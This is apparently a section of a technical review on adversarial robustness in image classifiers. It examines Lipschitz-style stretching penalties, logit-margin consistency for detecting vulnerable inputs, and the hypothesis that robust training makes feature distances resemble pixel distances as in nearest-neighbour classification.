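The guarantees shrink with depth because the network cannot increase distances between images but can decrease them. Each layer that brings images closer together also reduces the lead of the correct class. The raw pixels therefore have the largest guarantee, while the learned features improve accuracy by less than one percentage point.

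Some of this weakness comes from the half-difference bound. For 1-NN on MNIST pixels, the exact method gave an average margin of 1.49 on a sample of 100 correctly classified digits, so this bound probably misses about a third of the true margin. In the first layer, Sitawarin and Wagner's attack needed an average change of 1.82, more than twice the guarantee of 0.86, so the true average is between the two.

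### Training a feature map to stretch less

Building a limit into a network restricts what it can learn. Khan and colleagues try a cheaper method, which only penalises stretching during training. For each training image x, they add random Gaussian noise to get a neighbour y, and then add to the loss

max(0, |h(x) − h(y)|² − L²·|x − y|²)

The target L is 0.032, and this penalty has a weight of 10. Computing it takes one extra pass through the network per training step, which is much less computation than searching for an attack.

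The experiment tests feature maps trained with and without the penalty, each combined with three kinds of last layer: an ordinary softmax layer, a linear support vector machine (SVM), and a nearest-prototype rule with one prototype per class. Khan and colleagues train the softmax layer together with the feature map, then freeze the features and fit the other two last layers to them. The prototypes are images, which the classifier passes through the feature map before comparing distances.

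The feature maps are small, with two convolutional layers for MNIST and three for CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. The table shows clean accuracy without and with the penalty, averaged over five splits of the data.

| Last layer | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 98.2% → 98.4% | 79.0% → 76.3% | 73.2% → 65.2% |
| SVM | 98.3% → 98.5% | 78.8% → 76.8% | 78.1% → 68.4% |
| Prototypes | 97.8% → 98.1% | 79.2% → 76.5% | 76.4% → 67.2% |

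#### Accuracy under attack

The penalty helps most on MNIST. Under a multi-step l-infinity attack of size 0.20, the prototype classifier with the penalty kept an accuracy of about 53 per cent, while all three classifiers without it fell to nearly zero. In an attack that searches for the smallest successful l2 change, the average change needed for the prototype classifier was 2.93 with the penalty and 1.57 without it. For both linear last layers, the penalty raised the average from 0.91 to 1.79.

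On CIFAR-10, the prototype classifier with the penalty was the most robust of the six under l-infinity attacks. But the average l2 change needed to fool the prototype classifiers was 0.194 with or without the penalty. The paper is also inconsistent about the other last layers. According to its results section, the penalty clearly helped softmax and the SVM against small l-infinity attacks, but according to its discussion, they did not improve.

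On Imagenette, the SVM with the penalty did best against the multi-step attack, and the prototypes with the penalty did best against most single-step attacks, though at the largest attack size their accuracy was only 10.8 per cent. The average l2 change for the prototypes rose from 0.387 to 0.414. This increase is too small to rely on, because the average for the softmax classifier without the penalty was 0.36 in one run and 0.46 in another.

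Khan and colleagues conclude that the choice of last layer matters more than the penalty. They attribute this to the nearest-prototype rule having a margin of its own, which they say a softmax layer lacks. This can't be the explanation, because every softmax layer has a feature margin, and with one prototype per class the rule gives the same labels as a softmax layer with suitable weights and biases. The prototypes may still put the boundaries in better places, but the result could also come from the attacks, which raised the usual cross-entropy loss for softmax and the SVM and a distance-based loss for the prototypes. Converting the prototypes into a linear layer and attacking all three models with the same losses would help to separate the effect of the boundaries from that of the attacks.

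#### Why the robustness is empirical

Khan and colleagues do not claim certified robustness, because training did not reach the target L. They measured how often the distance between an image and its noisy neighbour stretched by more than 0.032.

| Data set | Weight of the penalty | Pairs over the limit | Average stretch | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 25% | 0.028 | 98.3% |
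| MNIST | 100 | 4% | 0.021 | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95% | 0.081 | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 40% | 0.034 | 67.0% |
| Imagenette | 10 | 55% | 0.041 | 66.5% |
| Imagenette | 100 | 13% | 0.023 | 30.7% |

Even if no sampled pair exceeded the limit, this would not establish the Lipschitz constant, because an attacker looks for the steepest direction and random noise rarely points that way. A linear map from 3,072 pixel values to 64 features, the sizes used for CIFAR-10, stretches a random direction on average by at most about a seventh of its largest stretch. If the trained feature map is nearly linear over such distances, an average stretch of 0.081 implies a largest stretch of at least 0.56. The same calculation for MNIST gives about 0.20, which is six times the target, although the average stretch is below the target.

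The attacks were also limited, because Khan and colleagues used a single random start for each multi-step attack and did not run AutoAttack, a standard combination of stronger attacks. They also warn of a mistake in their early experiments, where they included the stretching penalty in the loss that the attack was meant to increase. This partly misdirected the attack and made the networks look far more robust than they were.

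### Ranking inputs instead of bounding their margins

For some purposes a guaranteed distance is unnecessary. If a network's operators only want to know which images are easiest to attack, it is enough for the feature margin or logit margin to put images in the right order. Ngnawé and colleagues call a network *margin-consistent* if, for every two inputs x₁ and x₂,

input margin(x₁) ≤ input margin(x₂) exactly when logit margin(x₁) ≤ logit margin(x₂)

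They prove that margin consistency is necessary and sufficient for a threshold on the logit margin to detect vulnerable images, meaning those whose input margin is at most ε. If a network is margin-consistent, then for any finite set of images and any ε, some threshold separates the vulnerable images from the others without error. If it is not, the input margin and the logit margin order some pair of images differently. One can then choose an ε for which only one of the two is vulnerable, and no threshold on the logit margin will pick out that image alone.

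A bounded Lipschitz constant does not imply margin consistency. Under the linear map that multiplies the second coordinate by 10, for which L = 10, one input can have feature and input margins of 0.283, while another has a feature margin of 0.3 but an input margin of 0.03. The feature margins then rank the second input as more robust, although its input margin is smaller. Conversely, a network's feature margins can rank every image correctly even when all the input margins are tiny.

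#### How to measure it

Ngnawé and colleagues estimated the input margin of each test image with FAB, an attack that has no fixed budget and searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. They compared the rankings of the images by the two margins using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of image pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a value of 0.75 means that 87.5 per cent of pairs are in the same order.

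FAB gives upper bounds on the margins, so errors in the attack can distort the ranking. In a check against AutoAttack, adversarial accuracy at 8/255 calculated from the estimated margins differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100.

They tested 32 robustly trained networks on these two data sets for l-infinity changes, and added 15 more for l2 changes and for ImageNet. The fourth column of the table gives the probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable image has a smaller logit margin than a randomly chosen robust one. The last column gives the share of robust images that a detector would wrongly flag if it caught 95 per cent of the vulnerable ones.

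| Data and size of change | Networks | Rank correlation | Correct order, vulnerable against robust | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 17 | 0.68 to 0.82 | 93% to 98% | 13% to 33% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255, exceptions | 2 | 0.28 and 0.43 | 67% and 83% | 83% and 83% |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 13 | 0.74 to 0.85 | 94% to 98% | 12% to 30% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 10 | 0.66 to 0.80 | 96% to 99% | 6% to 22% |
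| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 5 | 0.63 to 0.78 | 91% to 96% | 25% to 36% |

For most of these networks, the logit margin is a useful warning sign that takes very little compute, though a detector based on it wrongly flags up to a third of the robust images. It can also save a lot of work in testing. Ngnawé and colleagues attacked only 500 images to find a suitable threshold, then estimated the adversarial accuracy of the consistent networks quite accurately from the logit margins of all 10,000 images. The estimates for the two exceptions were poor.

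The results provide little evidence about networks with standard training. Ngnawé and colleagues left these networks out because an attacker can fool them on practically every image, so there are almost no robust images to tell apart from the vulnerable ones.

#### The two failures

The two exceptions show that a network can be robust without being margin-consistent. One has an adversarial accuracy of 41 per cent and the other 64 per cent, among the highest in the comparison. Both were trained with methods that try to enlarge the input margin directly. Two networks are too few to show that these methods are the cause, but the pattern seems worth testing.

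Replacing the logit margin with the exact feature margin hardly helped, although the features did contain more information about the input margin. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network on 5,000 training images to predict the estimated input margin from the feature vector. Its predictions had correlations of 0.57 and 0.62 with the estimated input margins of test images, and false alarms fell from 83 per cent to 51 and 33 per cent. For these networks, distance to the softmax boundary was a poor summary of the information about robustness in their features.

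#### Why the ranking might hold

Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that robust feature maps behave roughly like an *isometry* (a map that preserves distances) up to a scaling factor, at least in directions perpendicular to the boundary. The closest boundary point in input space would then correspond to the closest one in feature space. To rank images correctly by feature margin, the scaling factor must also be about the same for each image. If it is 1 for one image and 10 for another, their feature margins can be in the wrong order, as with the linear map.

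Neural collapse could remove all information about the input margin from the feature margin. If all the dog pictures had the same feature vector, they would all have the same feature margin, whatever their input margins were. Real collapse is incomplete, and Ngnawé and colleagues think the remaining differences from the class mean carry this information. They did not test how the ranking changes as collapse progresses.

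#### Later uses of the logit margin

Later work uses the score without settling these questions. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes the logit margin as a common measure for choosing which images to attack during training. Its version subtracts the highest score among the wrong classes from the correct class's score, so it is negative for misclassified images. Using the logit margin to select images does not test whether it ranks them by input margin.

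*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) considers both the clean logit margin and how far a change to the image moves the scores. A label flips from i to j when the change raises score_j relative to score_i by at least the initial gap between them. The logit margin measures only that gap, so it ranks images well by robustness only if the possible gains are similar across images. The paper's image changes include random noise, which is much weaker than an attack that searches for the largest gain.

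An attacker could also try to deceive the detector. The adversarial examples that Ngnawé and colleagues found with FAB had very small logit margins, so the detector would flag nearly all of them. But FAB is designed to stop close to the boundary. An attacker with a larger budget can push the features further into the wrong class, as in the leap that Su and colleagues observed, and the altered image may then have a large logit margin. Ngnawé and colleagues leave such attacks to future work.

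## Whether robust training makes feature distances follow input distances

The suggestion by Ngnawé and colleagues that robust feature maps roughly preserve distances concerns short moves towards a decision boundary. Kim and colleagues make a broader claim, about distances between different images. Their argument has three steps:

1. Robust training makes a network agree with 1-NN on raw inputs, at least close to the training data.
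2. 1-NN depends only on distances between inputs, so these distances also affect the network's features.
3. Features shaped by input distances separate the classes less sharply, which might explain why robust networks do worse on new data.

Kim and colleagues present the last step only as an idea worth exploring. They cite *Understanding the robustness-accuracy tradeoff by rethinking robust fairness* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2021) for the weaker separation.

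The agreement with 1-NN holds inside the small balls around training images, but the claims about features are much less certain.

### Kim's own measurement

Kim later compared the distances directly. According to the abstract of Kim's doctoral thesis, *On the Significance of Distance in Machine Learning*, distances in feature space resemble distances in input space more closely after robust training than after standard training, which is what the hypothesis predicts.

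The abstract gives no numbers and does not name the networks, the data sets or the measure of similarity. A rise in correlation from 0.05 to 0.10 would fit its wording as well as a rise from 0.2 to 0.8. The four papers in the thesis cover plankton identification, a formula for metric learning, the Voronoi-epsilon measure and class hierarchies, so the comparison is probably in the thesis's own text and may not have been peer reviewed separately. The University of Bergen's defence notice, *Disputas : Hyeongji Kim*, refers readers to the university's archive or, if that doesn't work, to the candidate.

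Even if the effect were large, its cause would be uncertain. It could be agreement with 1-NN, as Kim and colleagues propose, or something else that robust training does to features.

### Equal labels don't fix the distances

The three-layer network of Verma and colleagues agrees with 1-NN everywhere, but in its second layer all pairs of training images are the same distance apart. By contrast, each unit in the first layer compares an input's distances to two training points, so two inputs have different values in a unit exactly when the bisector of those two points lies between them.

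If the training points are at 0, 1 and 3 on a line, the bisectors are at 0.5, 1.5 and 2. Two of the network's units change at each bisector because the network compares every pair in both orders.

| Pair of training points | Input distance | First-layer distance | Second-layer distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | √2 = 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | √4 = 2 | 1.41 |
| 0 and 3 | 3 | √6 = 2.45 | 1.41 |

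The network's first layer preserves the order of the distances, but its second layer loses it completely. Whether features follow input distances can therefore depend on the layer, so the network's agreement with 1-NN doesn't determine it.

Neural collapse creates a further difficulty for the hypothesis. Su and colleagues found that adversarial training can produce nearly the same simplex on training images as standard training does. Under perfect collapse, two training images have a feature distance of zero if they share a class and a fixed positive distance if they don't. With ten equally large classes, about one pair in ten shares a class, and the correlation between feature distance and pixel distance is

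r = √(0.1 × 0.9) × g/s = 0.3 × g/s

Here g is the average pixel distance between pairs from different classes minus the average between pairs from the same class, and s is the standard deviation of all the pixel distances. If g is half of s, the correlation is 0.15. The formula doesn't depend on how the network was trained, so feature distances would correlate equally well with pixel distances in perfectly collapsed standard and robust networks.

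Any difference on training images must then come from incomplete collapse. Such a difference is quite possible, since TRADES left the features about ten times as scattered as adversarial training did. Collapse restricts differences much less on test images, where features are scattered in any case.

### Other evidence about distances

The evidence is clearest for very short distances. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) compares the features of clean and attacked images using CKA, a measure of how similar two sets of features are. The two sets differ considerably in standard networks but are much alike in adversarially trained ones. This held for every learning scheme it tested, including contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell whether two pictures are versions of the same image.

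Adversarial training therefore keeps two inputs close in feature space if they differ only by an attack, but this is nearly what the training optimizes for. The hypothesis concerns distances between different images, which are usually much farther apart than an attack can move an input.

Robust networks seem to classify images in similar ways. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) examined nine robust ImageNet networks with a measure of how similarly two systems lean towards particular classes on each image. Networks with similar adversarial training had an average similarity of 0.69, with a spread of 0.09, despite their different architectures. They differed from networks without adversarial training.

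Either a shared dependence on pixel distance or a shared preference for large shapes over fine texture could produce this pattern, and the comparison did not include raw pixels. In the same comparison, robust networks resembled recordings from V4 and IT, two visual areas of the macaque brain, no more than standard networks did.

Pixel distance also differs from distance as people perceive it. The mismatch that Engstrom and colleagues describe in standard networks is between feature distances and human perception. Shifting a striped pattern sideways by one stripe can change nearly every pixel, though a person hardly notices. If a robust network gives the original and shifted patterns similar features, its feature distances have moved closer to human perception and further from pixel distance.

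#### Making features follow the input on purpose

Two other works reverse the direction of the hypothesis. They force features to follow input distances and look for an effect on robustness.

In *Isometric Representations in Neural Networks Improve Robustness*, Beshkov, Verhellen and Lepperød (2022) train networks both to classify images and to preserve the distances between inputs of the same class. They report that this improves robustness.

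*Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024) builds on an earlier method that made a network's features resemble activity in V1, the first area of the visual cortex. The similarity between two images' V1 responses, as estimated by a predictive model, correlated strongly (0.83) with the similarity between their pixels. The paper therefore replaces the brain data with pixel similarity, which is far easier to obtain, and proposes this as a way to make networks more robust.

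Both works suggest that making feature distances follow input distances is one way to make a classifier more robust, but they don't establish that robust training alone has this effect. In Su and colleagues' adversarially trained networks, collapse even shrank the feature distances within each class.

### What a network can represent and what training finds

Verma and colleagues' network is not evidence that training would find 1-NN, because they calculate the hidden weights directly from the training images and leave only the last layer free. Gradient descent could not adjust the hidden weights anyway. The hidden units output 0 or 1, so a small change to a weight nearly always leaves the output unchanged, which makes the gradient zero.

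Verma and colleagues also construct a version with ReLU units, which have useful slopes. It gives the 1-NN answer at an input if a setting called the gate width is no larger than the gap between the squared distances to the nearest and second-nearest training points. This gap shrinks to zero at the boundaries of the Voronoi cells, so their theorem gives no single gate width that works for every input.

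#### Infinitely wide and deep networks

Gradient descent provably arrives at 1-NN in one setting. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2022), in *Wide and Deep Neural Networks Achieve Optimality for Classification*, study two-class networks whose width, and then depth, grows without limit. The result depends on the activation function φ, which each unit applies to its weighted sum of inputs. Let z be a standard normal random variable.

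| Average of φ(z) | Average slope of φ at z | Classifier in the limit | Example of φ(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 1-NN | (x² − 1)/√2 |
| Zero | Not zero | Weighted vote of all training points | (x³ + (√6 − 3)x)/√12 |
| Not zero | Any | Usually the most common class in the training set | ReLU |

An infinitely wide network acts like a *kernel machine*, which labels an input by its similarity to each training point. Radhakrishnan and colleagues study how this similarity changes as the network gets deeper. In one case, the similarity to every training point except the nearest becomes negligible, so the nearest point alone determines the label.

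In the second case, the weight of a training point is roughly 1/distance^α, where α depends on the activation function. Suppose there is one class-A point at distance 1 and two class-B points at distance 2. With α = 0.5, class B has a total weight of 1.41 and class A has 1, so the classifier predicts B. With α = 2, class B's total weight is only 0.5, so the classifier predicts A, the class of the nearest point. Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove that the classifier approaches the best possible accuracy as the training set grows if α equals the dimension of the data. 1-NN and the majority rule are two extremes, and neither is optimal.

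This is weak support for Kim and colleagues' hypothesis. The training involves no attacks, so the agreement with 1-NN comes from the activation function, not from robustness. The architecture also fixes the similarity between inputs before training begins, so training cannot reshape the features. In the limit, a ReLU network gives every input the same label, which real ReLU networks don't do.

#### When training misses a robust solution

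An ordinary two-layer ReLU network can end training far less robust than 1-NN. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) studies d-dimensional data in separate clusters, each with one of two labels. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular, so the clusters are far apart. The paper proves that some two-layer network is robust to changes of the order of √d, but that gradient descent with infinitely small steps approaches a network that misclassifies inputs after much smaller changes. The same small change causes errors on different inputs and in different trained networks.

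The reason lies in which solution the training prefers. Once the loss is low enough, the direction of the weights θ approaches a point that satisfies the first-order conditions of this problem:

minimise |θ|² subject to y_i·f(x_i) ≥ 1 for every training point

Here f is the network's output and y_i is the label, +1 or −1. The problem favours small weights but contains no term for the distance from x_i to the decision boundary in input space.

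Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, make the failure easy to calculate. They use K perpendicular cluster centres μ_k of length 1, with very little spread around them. Some of the clusters belong to the positive class and the others to the negative class. They compare two classifiers, which give the positive label when the result is above zero:

F(x) = max(0, Σ₊ μ_k·x) − max(0, Σ₋ μ_k·x)

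G(x) = Σ₊ max(0, μ_k·x)^p − Σ₋ max(0, μ_k·x)^p

Σ₊ and Σ₋ are sums over the positive and negative clusters, and p is at least 2. F uses only the sum of the centres in each class, while G uses each centre separately.

Suppose there are 50 clusters in each class, and the input is at a positive centre. An attacker moves it 0.01 away from the direction of every positive centre and 0.01 towards every negative one. This change has length 0.01 × √100 = 0.1. In F, the positive sum falls from 1 to 0.5 and the negative sum rises from 0 to 0.5, so the classes tie and moving any further changes the label. In G with p = 2, the positive part is still 0.98 and the negative part is only 0.005.

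In general, changes slightly longer than 1/√K are enough to flip the sign of F, while the sign of G stays the same under changes of up to about √2/2, or 0.71. The input margin of 1-NN is also √2/2 here, because the centres are √2 apart and the boundaries lie halfway between them. When p is very large, the largest μ_k·x decides the sign of G, so the sign matches the label of the nearest centre.

The hidden features of the two networks fit the hypothesis surprisingly well. In F's network, all the centres of one class have the same features, so the feature distances between them are zero. In G's network, which is more robust, each centre activates its own unit, and the features of any two centres are √2 apart, as the centres are in the input.

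But adversarial training plays no part in this difference. Min and Vidal's theorem covers the two formulas, and they only conjecture that gradient training reaches F with ReLU units and G with a modified activation function and p from 3 up to some limit. A partial analysis and experiments support the conjecture.

The example also counts against the last step of Kim and colleagues' argument, because it shows that weaker class separation, as measured by scatter, need not reduce accuracy. In G's features, two clusters of the same class are as far apart as two clusters of different classes, so a measure of scatter would show poor class separation. But both classifiers label clean inputs almost perfectly when the dimension is high enough.

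Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove in *Feature Averaging* that gradient descent tends to average the cluster centres in this way, and report the same tendency in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They argue that more detailed supervision can help. In the example, the network doesn't need to tell the centres apart to predict two labels, but it would if each of the 100 clusters had its own label.

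### Other explanations for the loss of accuracy

Robust training could make feature distances follow input distances and also reduce accuracy, without the first causing the second. Suppose each input has a strong coordinate of ±1, whose sign matches the label 90 per cent of the time, and a weak coordinate of ±0.1, whose sign always matches it. An attacker can move the input by up to 0.2.

| | Network that uses the weak coordinate | Network that uses the strong coordinate |
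|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 100% | 90% |
| Accuracy under attack | 0% | 90% |
| Agreement with 1-NN on clean inputs | 100% | 90% |

Input distances depend almost entirely on the strong coordinate, because a difference there is 2 and a difference in the weak coordinate is only 0.2. The robust network's features therefore follow input distances much better. But if the training set contains all four combinations of coordinates, only the other network agrees with 1-NN. The robust network loses accuracy because it does not use the weak coordinate, which is useful but fragile.

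The attack in this example is larger than half the distance between the classes, so the example doesn't describe CIFAR-10 training images at the usual budget. It only shows that a resemblance between feature and input distances is not enough to confirm the proposed cause. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) analyses a more developed model with robust and non-robust features. In that model, standard training learns the non-robust features well, and an attacker can defeat the network by replacing them with those of another class. If adversarial training reduces the network's use of such features, it changes distances in feature space without involving nearest neighbours.

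#### Capacity

A robust network may need more parameters. Frei and colleagues summarise two theoretical papers, by Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj and by Bubeck and Sellke, which show that, under certain assumptions, a small network cannot fit its training data with a small Lipschitz constant. A network that is too small would then have to give up either accuracy or robustness.

Limited network capacity seems unlikely to be the main cause on CIFAR-10, because the network that Yang and colleagues trained with access to the test images was large enough to represent a suitable classifier. Extra parameters aren't always sufficient, because Frei and colleagues' negative result holds for networks of any width.

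#### Overfitting

The evidence for overfitting is stronger, at least for accuracy under attack. Su and colleagues' robust networks did far worse on attacked test images than on attacked training images, and dropout, a common remedy for overfitting, helped Yang and colleagues' TRADES network on attacked test images. These results are weaker evidence about the loss of accuracy on clean images that Kim and colleagues want to explain.

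The dropout result is also compatible with their explanation. The network agreed less with 1-NN around the training images, as one would expect if imitating 1-NN on pixels harms generalisation.

#### The need for more data

A robust network has to learn the correct label for a whole region around each image, which plausibly takes more examples. This need for data may be part of Kim and colleagues' mechanism rather than a separate explanation. Pixel distance is a poor guide to class on CIFAR-10, so if robust features follow it, the network will need more examples to learn the same classes.

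Their account predicts a pattern that the others give no particular reason to expect. A robust network's additional errors should fall mostly on images whose nearest training images in pixel space belong to another class. The loss of accuracy should also be small on MNIST, where pixel neighbours usually share a class, and larger on photographs. Consistent with this, Khan and colleagues' penalty on stretching lowered softmax accuracy on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette but not on MNIST. But photographs are harder to classify in other ways too, so too little data or capacity could produce the same difference.

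### What a comparison of distances must control for

An untrained network already preserves much of the input's distance structure. *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights* (2015) compared three trained networks with a random one on CIFAR-10, measuring distances in the input and after the last convolutional layer. The trained networks preserved distances between randomly chosen pairs of images much as the random one did. Training mainly affected pairs near the class boundaries, where it moved the closest images of different classes further apart. An average over random pairs may therefore largely reflect the architecture, so a fair comparison includes an untrained copy of each network.

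Early in training, a network is less accurate and its features are still close to their untrained state. The feature distances of a robust network with lower clean accuracy might therefore follow input distances more closely just because training has changed its features less. Comparing it with a standard network whose training stopped at the same accuracy would help rule this out.

Class labels alone can make feature distances correlate with pixel distances. If images of the same class are slightly closer in pixels than images of different classes, any network that groups images by class will produce this correlation, as the formula for collapsed features shows. Computing the correlation separately within each class removes this effect. Separating training images from test images also helps, because collapse can erase the within-class feature distances for training images.

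Feature scale is easier to deal with, because rescaling all the features by the same factor doesn't change the correlations between distances. Kim's thesis proposes a metric-learning formula based on ratios of distances, which is also independent of scale, although the abstract doesn't connect it with comparing feature spaces. If one coordinate is much larger than the rest, it still dominates all the distances, and using a correlation doesn't correct for that.

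The number of feature dimensions also affects the result. If a random linear map has m outputs, squared distances after suitable rescaling typically differ from the originals by a fraction of about √(2/m). This is 18 per cent for 64 features and 3 per cent for 2,048, so feature distances can follow input distances more closely in a wider network even if it has learned nothing. The standard and robust networks should therefore have the same architecture, and their features should be taken from the same layer.

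Finally, the comparison should measure distances between images in the same norm as the attacks used in training. A network trained against l-infinity attacks agrees locally with 1-NN under l-infinity distance, but two images can be close in l2 and far apart in l-infinity if a few pixels differ strongly. Measuring only l2 distances for such a network would test a different claim from the one Kim and colleagues derive from their theorem.
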